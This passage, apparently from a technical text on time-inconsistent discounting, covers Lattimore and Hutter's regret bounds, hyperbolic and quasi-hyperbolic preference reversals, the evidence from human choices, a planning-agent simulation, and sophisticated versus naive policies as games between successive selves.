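A receding horizon violates the proportionality condition badly, but many discounts violate it only slightly, for instance because a computer rounds the weights. Lattimore and Hutter prove that slight violations do only slight harm. They measure the harm by the regret, which is the value of the precommitted policy minus the value of the naive policy, both by the first self's weights. They measure the violation by how far each self's weights are from the next self's, on the dates still ahead of both:

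$$\Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty} \left| d^k_i - d^{k+1}_i \right| .$$

Choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, and let $t$ be the earliest time from which the first self expects at most $\varepsilon$ of further weighted reward under any policy. The continuity theorem states that

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1} .$$

The weights should be on a common scale before the theorem is applied. A geometric agent with weights $\gamma^{i-k}$ at age $k$ never changes its plans, yet every $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ equals 1. With the equivalent weights $\gamma^i$, all the differences are zero, and so is the bound.

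The proof changes the precommitted policy into the naive one a step at a time. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that acts naively before time $k$ and from then on keeps to the plan made by the self at time $k$. Then $\pi_1$ is the precommitted policy. Write $R^\pi \cdot d$ for the expected rewards of $\pi$ weighted by $d$, and split the difference between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_t$ as follows:

$$(R^{\pi_1}-R^{\pi_t})\cdot d^1 = (R^{\pi_1}-R^{\pi_t})\cdot(d^1-d^2) + (R^{\pi_1}-R^{\pi_t})\cdot d^2 .$$

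The two policies take the same action at time 1, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the first term on the right is at most $\Delta_{1,2}$. In the second term, replacing $\pi_1$ with $\pi_2$ cannot lower the value, because $\pi_2$ follows the plan that the self at time 2 considers best. This leaves $(R^{\pi_2}-R^{\pi_t})\cdot d^2$, which has the same form as the original expression but starts one step later. Repeating the argument adds $\Delta_{2,3}$, $\Delta_{3,4}$, up to $\Delta_{t-1,t}$, and the last remainder is $(R^{\pi_t}-R^{\pi_t})\cdot d^t = 0$. Finally, $\pi_t$ and the naive policy act identically before time $t$, so the first self's values for them differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

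The published proof compares each plan with the naive policy instead of with $\pi_t$. One of its last steps then requires that the self at time $t$ expects little further reward, but the theorem assumes this only of the first self. Using $\pi_t$ removes this requirement and gives the same bound. The 2011 version by Lattimore and Hutter had an extra term for the distance between the weights at times 1 and $t$, which this argument shows to be unnecessary.

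The bound on regret is small when the discount weights change only because of rounding errors. Suppose an agent is meant to use the weights $0.9^i$, but at each age every weight may be off by up to one part in a million. Then $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ is at most two millionths of the total weight from time $k+1$ on. Summing these bounds over the agent's lifetime gives a regret of at most 0.00016, compared with a maximum possible value of 9.

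The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a plain receding horizon. Each step adds one new date with weight 1, so every $\Delta_{k,k+1}$ is 1. The first self gives no weight to rewards from time $H+1$ onward, so the bound is $H$, the most the first self could collect. In the delay environment, the actual regret is only $H/(H+1)$.

### How tight the bound is

In other environments the regret comes very close to the bound. Lattimore and Hutter construct one for any $t$ of 3 or more, using a small number $\alpha$. The case $t=4$ shows how it works. The weights are:

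| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self at time 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Self at time 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self at time 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $\alpha$ |

At every time, the agent gives no weight to its current reward. It starts on a main road that gives no reward, with exits at times 2 and 3. If it leaves at time 2, it gets a reward of $1-\alpha$ at both times 2 and 3. If it leaves at time 3, it gets the slightly higher reward of $1-\alpha^2$, but only at time 3. If it never leaves, it gets a reward of $\alpha$ at time 4.

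The first self plans to leave at time 2, for a value of $2(1-\alpha)$. At time 2, the agent no longer counts the reward for that time, and the later exit gives a slightly larger reward at time 3, so it stays on the road. At time 3 it cares only about time 4 and stays on again. It ends up with a reward of $\alpha$ at time 4, to which the first self gives no weight. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the regret is 1.98. The successive differences are 1, $1+\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so the bound is 2.02.

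For general $t$ the regret is $(t-2)(1-\alpha)$ and the bound is $t-2+2\alpha$, so no better bound of this kind can hold for all discount matrices. But the construction depends on selves who ignore the present, which none of the usual discounts produce, and the worst-case regret for a particular discount may be much smaller. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment maximises the regret for a given discount matrix.

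### Lookahead cut at $N$ steps

The theorem is most useful for an agent whose true weights are time-consistent but whose planner can see only $N$ steps ahead. Let $d_i$ be the true weights. At age $k$ the planner uses $d_i$ for times $k$ to $k+N-1$ and zero after that. Moving from age $k$ to age $k+1$ changes a single weight still ahead of the agent, that of time $k+N$, from zero to $d_{k+N}$. So $\Delta_{k,k+1} = d_{k+N}$. The first self gives no weight to anything from time $N+1$ on, so the theorem applies with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $t = N+1$:

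$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N} d_{k+N} = d_{N+1} + d_{N+2} + \cdots + d_{2N} .$$

Lattimore and Hutter print the limits of this sum as $N$ and $2N-2$, but by their own definitions the first self still gives weight to time $N$, so the limits should be $N+1$ and $2N$. With either pair of limits, the bound goes to zero as $N$ grows if the weights have a finite sum, so a long enough lookahead makes the regret as small as the designer likes. They note that this was well known for a single decision, and their result shows that the errors do not build up badly over many decisions.

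With weights $0.9^i$, whose total is 9, the bound is $9 \times 0.9^N(1-0.9^N)$:

| Steps of lookahead $N$ | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 2.04 |
| 20 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.046 |

Extra lookahead hardly improves the guarantee at first. Below about seven steps, the bound rises with $N$ because the first self can lose more over a longer window. For long windows, the bound halves with every 6.6 additional steps, which is the effective horizon of a geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$. A designer can therefore judge how much lookahead is enough by counting effective horizons.

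### Whose preferences regret measures

Regret is measured only by the first self's weights, but it is not obvious why the earliest self's preferences should take priority when selves disagree. The agent whose discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a reward of 0.7 at time 2 instead of waiting for 1 at time 3. This choice loses 0.18 by the first self's weights, which is the regret, but gains 0.2 by the second self's. If the change reflects a child growing up, few people would say that the child's weights should determine which choice is better.

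With truncated lookahead, judging by the first self can be misleading. In the delay environment, an agent with true weights $0.9^t$, a two-step window and no edge value plans at time 1 to stop at time 2, for 0.540. At time 2 it sees that stopping at time 3 is worth 0.547, so it waits and stops at time 3, which is optimal under the full list of weights. But the first self's window ended at time 2, so the first self gives the reward at time 3 no weight, and the regret is 0.540, the whole value of its plan.

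The first window is a limit on computation and not a preference, so the full list is the better standard here. The theorem can provide a bound by that standard too. For any policy, the value under the full list exceeds the value under the first window by at most the total weight after time $N$. By the full list, the truncated planner therefore loses at most

$$\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} d_i + \sum_{i=N+1}^{\infty} d_i .$$

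With weights $0.9^i$, this is 5.2 for ten steps of lookahead, which is too large to be very useful. For fifty steps it is 0.09, or about 1% of the highest possible value.

The equal-weight agent that waits forever in the delay environment does badly by the standards of all its selves. With a two-step window, stopping at time 2 would have been worth 2/3 to the selves at times 1 and 2, and the later selves would have lost nothing, since they receive nothing anyway.

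## Hyperbolic discounts and preference reversals

An agent with a receding horizon changes its plans because new dates keep entering its window. Hyperbolic weights leave no date out, but they still cause reversals, because the relative weight of two fixed dates changes as the agent approaches them. Under the weights $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$, the ratio between the weights on a later date $t_2$ and an earlier date $t_1$ is

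$$\frac{d^k_{t_2}}{d^k_{t_1}} = \frac{1+\kappa(t_1-k)}{1+\kappa(t_2-k)} .$$

When both dates are far away, this ratio is close to 1, so the agent discounts the later reward only slightly more than the earlier one. By the time $t_1$ arrives, the ratio has fallen to $1/(1+\kappa(t_2-t_1))$. Time consistency requires the same ratio at every age, so hyperbolic discounting is time-inconsistent for every positive $\kappa$.

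### A reversal step by step

Let $\kappa = 1$, and suppose that at time 5 the agent must choose between a reward of $11/21$, about 0.524, at once and a reward of 1 at time 7. Its preference at each age is as follows:

| Age | Weight on time 5 | Weight on time 7 | Value of 11/21 at time 5 | Value of 1 at time 7 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/7 | 0.105 | 0.143 | wait |
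| 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.131 | 0.167 | wait |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.175 | 0.200 | wait |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.262 | 0.250 | take 11/21 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.524 | 0.333 | take 11/21 |

Both rewards gain value as they come closer, but the earlier one gains faster. At times 1 to 3 the agent plans to wait for the larger reward, but at time 4 it comes to prefer the smaller one, which it takes at time 5. Under the agent's discount weights at time 1, this choice is worth 0.038 less than waiting.

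The figure $11/21$ comes from the proof by Lattimore and Hutter and is the midpoint between two thresholds. The self at time 1 waits if the early reward is below $5/7$, while the self at time 5 waits only if it is below $1/3$. Other early rewards between these thresholds also produce a reversal, but the timing varies. With an early reward of 0.65 the agent changes its mind at time 3, and with 0.4 it does not do so until time 5.

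More generally, let the early reward be $x$, and let a larger reward $y$ follow $g$ steps after it. When the early reward is $\tau$ steps away, the agent prefers it if $x/(1+\kappa\tau) > y/(1+\kappa(\tau+g))$, which simplifies to

$$\tau < \frac{xg}{y-x} - \frac{1}{\kappa} .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $2.2 - 1 = 1.2$ steps. The right-hand side is always finite, so a hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the larger reward whenever both rewards are far enough away. If $\kappa$ is below about 0.45, the right-hand side is negative and the agent waits even at time 5. A geometric agent compares $x$ with $\gamma^g y$ at every delay, so its preference never changes.

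Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and has little effect on the agent's behaviour. With a power of 1.1, the ratio between the two weights is 0.570 at time 3 and 0.467 at time 4, so the agent in the example still changes its mind at time 4.

### Quasi-hyperbolic weights

Economists often use a simpler curve, with weights 1, $\beta\delta$, $\beta\delta^2$, $\beta\delta^3$ and so on, where $\beta$ and $\delta$ lie between 0 and 1. The weights are geometric except that all those after the first are also multiplied by $\beta$. Their sum is finite whenever $\delta$ is below 1, so they are admissible in every environment.

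For the choice between time 5 and time 7, the ratio between the weights is

$$\frac{d^k_7}{d^k_5} = \begin{cases} \delta^2 & \text{if } k < 5,\\ \beta\delta^2 & \text{if } k = 5. \end{cases}$$

Before time 5, the penalty applies to both rewards, so it cancels. At time 5, it applies only to the later reward. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the ratio is 0.81 at times 1 to 4 and 0.486 at time 5. The agent therefore plans at times 1 to 4 to wait for the reward of 1, but at time 5 it takes the earlier reward of $11/21$. Any early reward between 0.486 and 0.81 produces the same reversal.

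The proportionality condition fails only at the present date. The self at time $k$ weights every later date $\delta^{-(k-1)}$ times as heavily as the first self does, but for time $k$ itself the multiple is larger by a factor of $1/\beta$, so the multiples are equal only if $\beta = 1$. All selves therefore agree on how to rank rewards that are still in the future for each of them. Hyperbolic selves can disagree even about those rewards, as the selves at times 3 and 4 do in the example.

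### The evidence from human choices

Both curves became popular because they seemed to fit how people value delayed money. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, people typically considered $15 immediately as good as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. With continuous compounding, these answers imply annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, whereas geometric discounting would give the same rate each time. A single hyperbola does not fit exactly either, because the three answers imply a $\kappa$ of 4, 3 and 1.9 per year. These values vary less than the discount rates but still fall by about half.

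Estimates from many other studies also suggest that people discount short delays more steeply. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins describes a comparison by Frederick and colleagues in which the estimated discount factor rises with the length of the delay studied. The relationship disappears without the studies that used delays of a year or less. This looks more like the quasi-hyperbolic curve, which is geometric after an initial drop, than like a hyperbola, which keeps flattening.

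Other experiments looked for reversals directly. In *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes* (Green, Fristoe and Myerson, 1994), people who chose the smaller, earlier of two hypothetical payments switched to the larger one when the same delay was added to both. Lattimore and Hutter cite the study for the finding that many people prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. A hyperbolic agent makes both choices if its $\kappa$ is above 0.5 per week. A geometric agent that prefers the $20 in the first choice also prefers it in the second. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as both delays shortened.

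These experiments test stationarity. They are evidence that people would reverse their plans only if we also assume that people apply the same discount curve at every age, and many of the students in Halevy's experiment did not.

More recently, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested in *Complexity and Time* whether the hyperbolic curves reflect preferences at all, or whether people produce them simply because delayed payments are hard to evaluate. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, and also to value immediate payments described as, for example, $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time. That payment is worth $30.64, and impatience should not affect how people value it because nobody has to wait for it.

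People made the same kind of error in both tasks. They valued the shrunken payments too low when there were few steps and too high when there were many, as if they discounted hyperbolically. Enke and colleagues converted each answer into the share of its value that a payment would lose per year of delay. In the task with real delays, this share fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. In the task without delays, where they treated each step as a month, it fell by 4.8 points. People who undervalued the shrunken payments also tended to undervalue the delayed ones (correlation 0.34).

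In a second test, people rated how sure they were of their valuations and answered some of the questions twice. Impatience fell only a tenth as much among answers that people were sure of and gave the same way twice as it did among the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90% of the pattern. This comparison alone cannot establish that figure, since people who are sure of their answers may also have different preferences. But their explanation is also supported by the task without delays, where the errors cannot come from time preferences.

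Enke and colleagues also found a smaller effect that valuation errors do not seem to explain. When they moved both payments four or six months into the future, the yearly loss of value fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, but the equivalent change in the task without delays had the opposite effect. One would expect this if people give some extra weight to the present, as in the quasi-hyperbolic model, but much less than the shape of the whole curve suggests. When they fitted that model to the task without delays, they got $\beta = 0.85$, which researchers would normally read as a clear preference for the present.

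### A simulation with a planning agent

Experimenters can set the discount weights of an artificial agent exactly, unlike those of a person. Lamont and colleagues did this on AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for simulating general reinforcement learning agents. For 200 steps, their agent chose between an immediate reward of 4 and a six-step path to a reward of 1,000.

The agent planned with Monte Carlo tree search. With geometric and hyperbolic weights, it drew 10,000 samples per decision and looked ten steps ahead. Power weights on later rewards soon become very small and hard to compare, so Lamont and colleagues used 100,000 samples and looked only seven steps ahead.

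They counted an action as inconsistent if it departed from the plan made one step earlier, and ignored older plans because the later part of a plan is unreliable near the edge of the search window. These are the results they reported:

| Discount | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma \le 0.4$ | takes only small rewards | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, $\gamma = 0.5$ | alternates irregularly | – | 0 |
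| Geometric, $\gamma \ge 0.6$ | always follows the path | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa = 1.8$ | keeps postponing the path | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, ten other values from 1 to 3 | always or never follows the path | 33,000 or 792 | 0 |
| Power, $t^{-1.01}$ | changes from small to large rewards | 15,412 | 0 |

At $\kappa = 1.8$, the agent postponed the path at all 200 steps, much as the receding-horizon agent keeps postponing its stop in the delay environment. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination.

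The power agent took only small rewards for about 100 steps. It then collected the large reward between spells of small ones, which shortened until it followed the path to the large reward every time. Its total of 15,412 must consist of 15 large rewards and 103 small ones, because no other combination fits into 200 steps. Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the growing effective horizon of power weights. The agent became more farsighted with no recorded departure from its plans, as expected from a consistent discount.

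### Checking the simulation against its formulas

The counts of inconsistent actions for geometric and power discounting agree with the theorem, but the parameter values at which behaviour changes do not follow from the printed weights. For the hyperbolic agent, setting out at once is worth $1000/(1+5\kappa)$, and taking one small reward first is worth $4 + 1000/(1+6\kappa)$. At $\kappa = 1$ these values are 167 and 147, and at $\kappa = 3$ they are 62.5 and 56.6. The agent should therefore follow the path throughout the tested range, so the mismatch is not limited to $\kappa = 1.8$.

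The two published accounts also disagree about which agents were short-sighted. In the full paper, the agent took only small rewards when $\kappa$ was below 1.8 and followed the path when it was above. The conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues reports the opposite. A larger $\kappa$ makes the weights fall faster, so it should make the agent more short-sighted, as the abstract reports. But neither account matches the formula, which predicts no change in behaviour for $\kappa$ between 1 and 3.

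At higher values of $\kappa$, the formula does lead to endless postponement. At $\kappa = 10$, setting out at once is worth $1000/51 = 19.6$, taking one small reward first is worth $4 + 1000/61 = 20.4$, and taking two first is worth 18.4. The agent therefore plans to take one small reward and then set out, but at the next step it faces the same choice and makes the same plan. In a ten-step window, this happens for every $\kappa$ above about 8.

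The length of the window matters here because ten steps leave room for only one large reward. If the agent looked far enough ahead to count many, delaying the first would delay all the others, and at $\kappa = 10$ it would do better to set out at once.

The full paper reports that the short-sighted hyperbolic agents planned to take small rewards at all ten steps. The formula also rules out this plan. After one small reward, the agent can take six more or follow the path. The six small rewards together are worth less than $59/(1+6\kappa)$, while the large reward is worth $1000/(1+6\kappa)$. So however large $\kappa$ is, the agent should at least plan to follow the path later.

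The other two discounts show similar discrepancies. For the geometric agent at $\gamma = 0.4$, setting out at once is worth 10.2 and taking one small reward first is worth 8.1, so the agent should follow the path. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the values are 31.3 and 19.6. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent behaved irregularly there because the two policies were nearly equal in value, but these figures are not close. For the power agent, setting out at the first step is worth 164 and taking a small reward first is worth 144, so it should have followed the path from the beginning. The simulation illustrates procrastination and growing farsightedness, but it does not reliably show which parameter values produce them.

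### When a naive agent behaves like a consistent one

Lamont and colleagues could read the agent's plans from its search tree, but someone who sees only an agent's actions may be unable to tell whether its discount is consistent. For example, in the spending problem with three dates and logarithmic well-being, the person with sliding weights planned to divide 84 units into 42, 21 and 21 but consumed 42, 28 and 14, and an observer would see only the amounts consumed.

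A second person attaches weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 to the three dates and never changes them. This person plans to consume 42, 28 and 14, and does so. The first person consumes the same amounts, but only after abandoning a plan. Their consumption is identical for any starting stock, because both spend half of it at the first date and two thirds of the remainder at the second.

Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, proves a general version of this result in continuous time. A household receives an income, can save or borrow at interest, and must use up its wealth by a known date of death $T$. Its lifetime wealth consists of its savings and the present value of its future income. If well-being is logarithmic, a naive household with sliding weights $\lambda$ always spends its wealth at the rate

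$$m(t) = \frac{1}{\int_0^{T-t} \lambda(s)\,ds} ,$$

while a household with fixed weights $b(t)$ on dates spends at the rate $b(t)/\int_t^T b(s)\,ds$. The two rates are equal at every date if

$$b(t) = m(t)\,\exp\!\left(-\int_0^t m(s)\,ds\right),$$

up to a constant factor. Every naive household of this kind therefore has a consistent counterpart that consumes exactly the same amount at every moment. The weights $b$ do not depend on income, so changing the household's income does not reveal which kind it is.

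Feigenbaum extends the result to a wider family of utility functions, those with constant relative risk aversion, for which the consistent counterpart's weights also depend on the interest rate. Every naive household still has a consistent counterpart, whether or not the interest rate is constant. If the rate is constant, every consistent household also has a naive counterpart with sliding weights, but if the rate varies, it may not.

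The result also covers a receding horizon. In one of Feigenbaum's examples, a household lives from age 25 to 80 and gives equal weight to the next 19 years and none to later years. Until age 61 it spends exactly as if it discounted geometrically at about 5% a year, and after that as if it did not discount at all. But in the delay environment, an agent with a receding horizon of two or more steps waits forever and gets nothing. A consistent agent that values any future reward would not do that, because it could stop at a date it cares about and get something. The equivalence therefore depends on the spending problem, where a change of plan only shifts some consumption from one date to another.

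Feigenbaum concludes that non-exponential discounting is at worst a benign form of bounded rationality, and proposes judging the household's welfare by the consistent counterpart's weights. This avoids choosing between the household's earlier and later selves, but using those weights is still a choice, because the fact that the household and its counterpart behave identically doesn't establish that the counterpart's weights are the ones that matter. In the example with 84 units, the best outcome under those weights would be 42, 28 and 14, although the person at the first date would have preferred 42, 21 and 21.

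We can tell the two kinds of household apart from their plans, but not from their spending records. At the first date, the naive household plans to consume 21 at the second date, while the consistent household plans to consume 28. Feigenbaum considers experiments that elicit such plans largely artificial, because people rarely have to commit to one future option over another.

Comparing people's plans with their later choices is not enough to show time inconsistency if they learn something before they act. Strack and Taubinsky discuss an experiment in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose one on the day. This could happen without inconsistency. Suppose that a person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of well-being, and a 20% chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance,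 the healthy snack is better by 0.2 on average. On the day, the person will usually choose the unhealthy one, without any change in how they weigh the future.

The same problem affects estimates of how inconsistent people are. In another example from Strack and Taubinsky, a person plans to divide a task equally between two days, but when the first day arrives they do only 45% of it that day on average. Depending on what the person might have learned in between, these data imply a $\beta$ anywhere from 0.15, an extreme preference for the present, to 8.17, an extreme preference for the future. In the simulation by Lamont and colleagues, the agent had nothing to learn, so new information could not explain a change of plan. A designer who knows an agent's weights at every age can use the proportionality condition to determine whether the agent is consistent, without observing its behaviour.

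## Sophisticated policies: treating future selves as other players

An agent that knows its own discount weights for every age can predict which of its plans it will abandon. Strotz described two ways to respond. With precommitment, the agent makes its plan impossible to abandon or penalizes itself for abandoning it. With consistent planning, it chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow.

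### Binding oneself

Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. His modern examples include Christmas Clubs, savings schemes that people join despite poor returns. He chose to receive his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was more puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He thought this was because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

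It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is precommitting. The economist David Laibson suggested that people hold houses and pensions partly to limit their own later choices. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, replies that people have other reasons to buy a house, and that employers and governments may design pension schemes to steer people who do not foresee their later choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, offer another explanation, in which a person's preferences never change, but the person locks money away because having it available is a temptation that is unpleasant to resist. They prove that a model of this kind can fit any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory.

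### Consistent planning and Strotz's mistake

Strotz's solution to the second problem was wrong. He considered a person who controls consumption over a very short interval, and he held fixed the total consumed in that interval. The person can then decide only how to spread that total over the interval, so only the discounting of very short delays matters. Strotz concluded that a person who plans consistently behaves like a geometric discounter with factor $k = e^{\lambda'(0)}$, where $\lambda'(0)$ is the slope of the true discount curve at the present moment.

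But a person can also consume more or less during the interval and leave a different amount for later. This choice depends on the whole curve and what the later selves will do with the money. Strotz mentioned a discrete-time version in which each self chooses its own period's consumption, but he set it aside as more complex and less fruitful. Pollak's *Consistent Planning* (1968) exposed the defect, and later work used the discrete-time version.

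The spending problem with 84 units, logarithmic well-being and sliding weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 shows the difference. As before, the second self consumes two thirds of whatever it receives and leaves the rest to the last self. If the first self consumes $c$, its value is therefore

$$\ln c + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(\tfrac23(84-c)\big) + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(\tfrac13(84-c)\big) = \ln c + \ln(84-c) + \text{constant} .$$

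The best choice is $c = 42$, and the three selves consume 42, 28 and 14. The discrete counterpart of Strotz's rule discounts by 1/2 at every step and gives 48, 24 and 12. This plan is worth 6.703 under the first self's weights, compared with 6.723 for the correct solution.

The naive person also consumed 42, 28 and 14. Pollak proved that with logarithmic well-being the naive and sophisticated paths are always the same. How the second self divides its money only adds a constant to the first self's value, so foreseeing that division doesn't change how much the first self should leave.

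Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend this to well-being of the form $c^{1-\theta}/(1-\theta)$, where a higher $\theta$ means a stronger wish to keep consumption even. They prove that, for any inconsistent discount, the sophisticated person saves a larger share of wealth than the naive one when $\theta$ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1, except in the last two periods, when both save the same share. In the example with 84 units, if $\theta = 2$, the naive person consumes 34.8 at the first date and the sophisticated person 34.5. If $\theta = 1/2$, the naive person consumes 56 and the sophisticated person 57.9.

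The first self regards the second self's division of the money as partly wasteful. If $\theta$ is high, the first self leaves more money to make up for the waste, and if $\theta$ is low, it leaves less because saving achieves less. The result can fail when people face borrowing limits or risky wages, because the share a later self consumes then depends on how much it receives.

### Each self as a player

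Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers. The eldest living brother controls the income from an estate, and everyone knows that he will die within the year and the next eldest will take over. He can tie up the estate in a trust or favour the brothers he prefers. Peleg and Yaari (1973) formalised this as a game in which each decision date is a separate player. They looked for Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only its own action. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gives conditions under which such an equilibrium exists.

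Lattimore and Hutter apply the same idea to arbitrary history-based environments. The self at time $t$ chooses only the action at time $t$, and it judges the resulting rewards by its own discount vector $d^t$. A policy $\pi$ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every time $t$ and every history $h_{<t}$,

$$V^{\pi}_{d^t}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; V^{\tilde\pi}_{d^t}(h_{<t})$$

for every policy $\tilde\pi$ that differs from $\pi$ only at time $t$. The condition covers histories that the agent will never reach if it follows $\pi$. This rules out empty threats, because a self cannot rely on a later self to do something that the later self would not want to do when the time came.

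Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the definition with an agent whose discount vectors are $d^1 = (2,1,2)$ and $d^2 = (*,3,1)$, where the asterisk marks a date that has already passed. At time 1 the agent can take a reward of 4, after which it gets nothing, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, then at time 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and receive 3 more at time 3. (Some of these numbers exceed 1, but dividing all the weights by 3 and all the rewards by 4 brings them into range without changing any choice.)

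| Rewards at times 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the self at time 1 | Value to the self at time 2 | Policy that leads to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 | sophisticated |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 | naive |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 | precommitted |

The first self likes the third row best. A precommitted agent continues, waits for the last reward and gets a value of 9. A naive agent also continues, but its second self assigns a value of 9 to taking the 3 at once and 6 to waiting, so it takes the 3. This leaves the first self with a value of 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards and sees that continuing would lead to a value of 5, so it takes the 4 for a value of 8.

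The table also shows that the first self would gain 1 in value if it could bind the second. Because it gives weight 2 to rewards at time 1, it would give up as much as 0.5 at time 1 for a device that does so. A penalty of slightly more than 1 for taking the 3 would also work. The second self would then value the 3 at less than 6 and would wait, so the agent would never incur the penalty.

### When foresight makes things worse

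The precommitted policy is the best of all policies by the first self's weights, so a sophisticated policy can never beat it. A sophisticated policy can also do worse than the naive policy by those weights. Suppose an agent has quasi-hyperbolic weights with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$, so it gives weight 1 to the present and 1/2 to every later date. It can collect a single reward, worth 0.25 at time 1, 0.4 at time 2, 0.6 at time 3 or 1 at time 4.

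The naive agent expects to wait for the reward of 1, which is worth 0.5 to it in advance. It waits at times 1 and 2, but at time 3 it prefers the immediate 0.6. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 0.6 at time 3. At time 2 it would therefore compare 0.4 now with half of 0.6, and take the 0.4. At time 1 it compares 0.25 now with half of 0.4, and takes the 0.25.

The first self values the naive agent's reward at 0.3 and the sophisticated agent's at 0.25. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such haste preproperation, the opposite of procrastination. Each self in the example expects its successor to be impatient, so it has less reason to wait. Lattimore and Hutter remark that a game-theoretic approach may greatly reduce regret when a discount is very inconsistent, but in this example it increases regret.

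### Why an equilibrium exists

In a game with a last time step, backward induction always finds an equilibrium. The last self chooses its best action after every possible history, the self before it chooses its best action given those choices, and so on back to time 1. This method can't start in an endless environment, because there is no last self. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists if the sets of actions and observations are finite and the discounted reward from the far future becomes negligible, the same assumptions that guarantee a best policy.

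They first cut the environment off at date $n$ by setting all later rewards to zero. For each $n$, backward induction gives an equilibrium $\pi_n$ of this shortened game. The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence of the $\pi_n$ converges to a policy $\pi$. This means that for any date, the policies far enough along the subsequence agree with $\pi$ on everything the agent does up to that date.

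To check that $\pi$ is an equilibrium, let $\tilde\pi$ be $\pi$ with a different action at time $t$, and let $\tilde\pi_n$ be $\pi_n$ with the same change. Write $\tilde V_n$ for value in the game cut off at $n$. All the values below are those of the self at time $t$ at a given history, for large $n$ in the subsequence:

$$V^{\pi} \;\approx\; V^{\pi_n} \;\ge\; \tilde V_n^{\pi_n} \;\ge\; \tilde V_n^{\tilde\pi_n} \;\approx\; V^{\tilde\pi} .$$

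The first step holds because $\pi_n$ and $\pi$ agree until a late date, and policies that agree for long enough have nearly equal values. The second holds because removing late rewards cannot raise a value. The third holds because $\pi_n$ is an equilibrium of the shortened game. The last holds because restoring the late rewards changes the value very little, and $\tilde\pi_n$ agrees with $\tilde\pi$ until a late date. As $n$ grows, the errors in the first and last steps go to zero, so the self at time $t$ cannot gain from the change.

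In their 2011 version, Lattimore and Hutter stated the theorem under a weaker condition, which is not enough here either. In the earlier example, the agent gives every reward a weight of 1 and can end the game at step $t$ by collecting $1 - 2^{-t}$. If some self would collect, no later self would, because otherwise waiting would give a larger reward. But then the next self would get nothing by waiting and should collect, a contradiction. If no self ever collects, the first self gains by collecting. So this game has no equilibrium of any kind.

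The assumption of finitely many actions matters too. Gul and Pesendorfer, developing an example by Peleg and Yaari, show that Strotz's rule may have no solution when a person can choose any amount of consumption in a range. A tiny change in what one self leaves can make a later self choose very differently, so the earlier self's value can jump and may have no maximum.

If the discount is time-consistent, the precommitted, naive and sophisticated policies all have the same value for every self. To prove this for the sophisticated policy, suppose some other policy were better from a given history. Because rewards in the far future add very little to the value, changing the sophisticated policy's actions on finitely many dates would be enough to improve it. But undoing those changes one date at a time, starting with the last, never lowers the value, because no self gains by changing its own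 action and all the selves rank policies the same way. The sophisticated policy is therefore at least as good as the supposed improvement, which is a contradiction.

### Why one discount vector may not be enough

Lattimore and Hutter argue that there is not always a single discount vector that makes a sophisticated agent's policy optimal in the ordinary way. In their counterexample, the first step leads at random to one of two branches, whatever the agent does. The left branch is the three-step choice described above, starting one step later. The right branch is the same, except that the tempting reward is 1 instead of 3. The weights also move one step later, so the self at time 2 has weights 2, 1 and 2 for times 2 to 4, and the self at time 3 has weights 3 and 1 for times 3 and 4.

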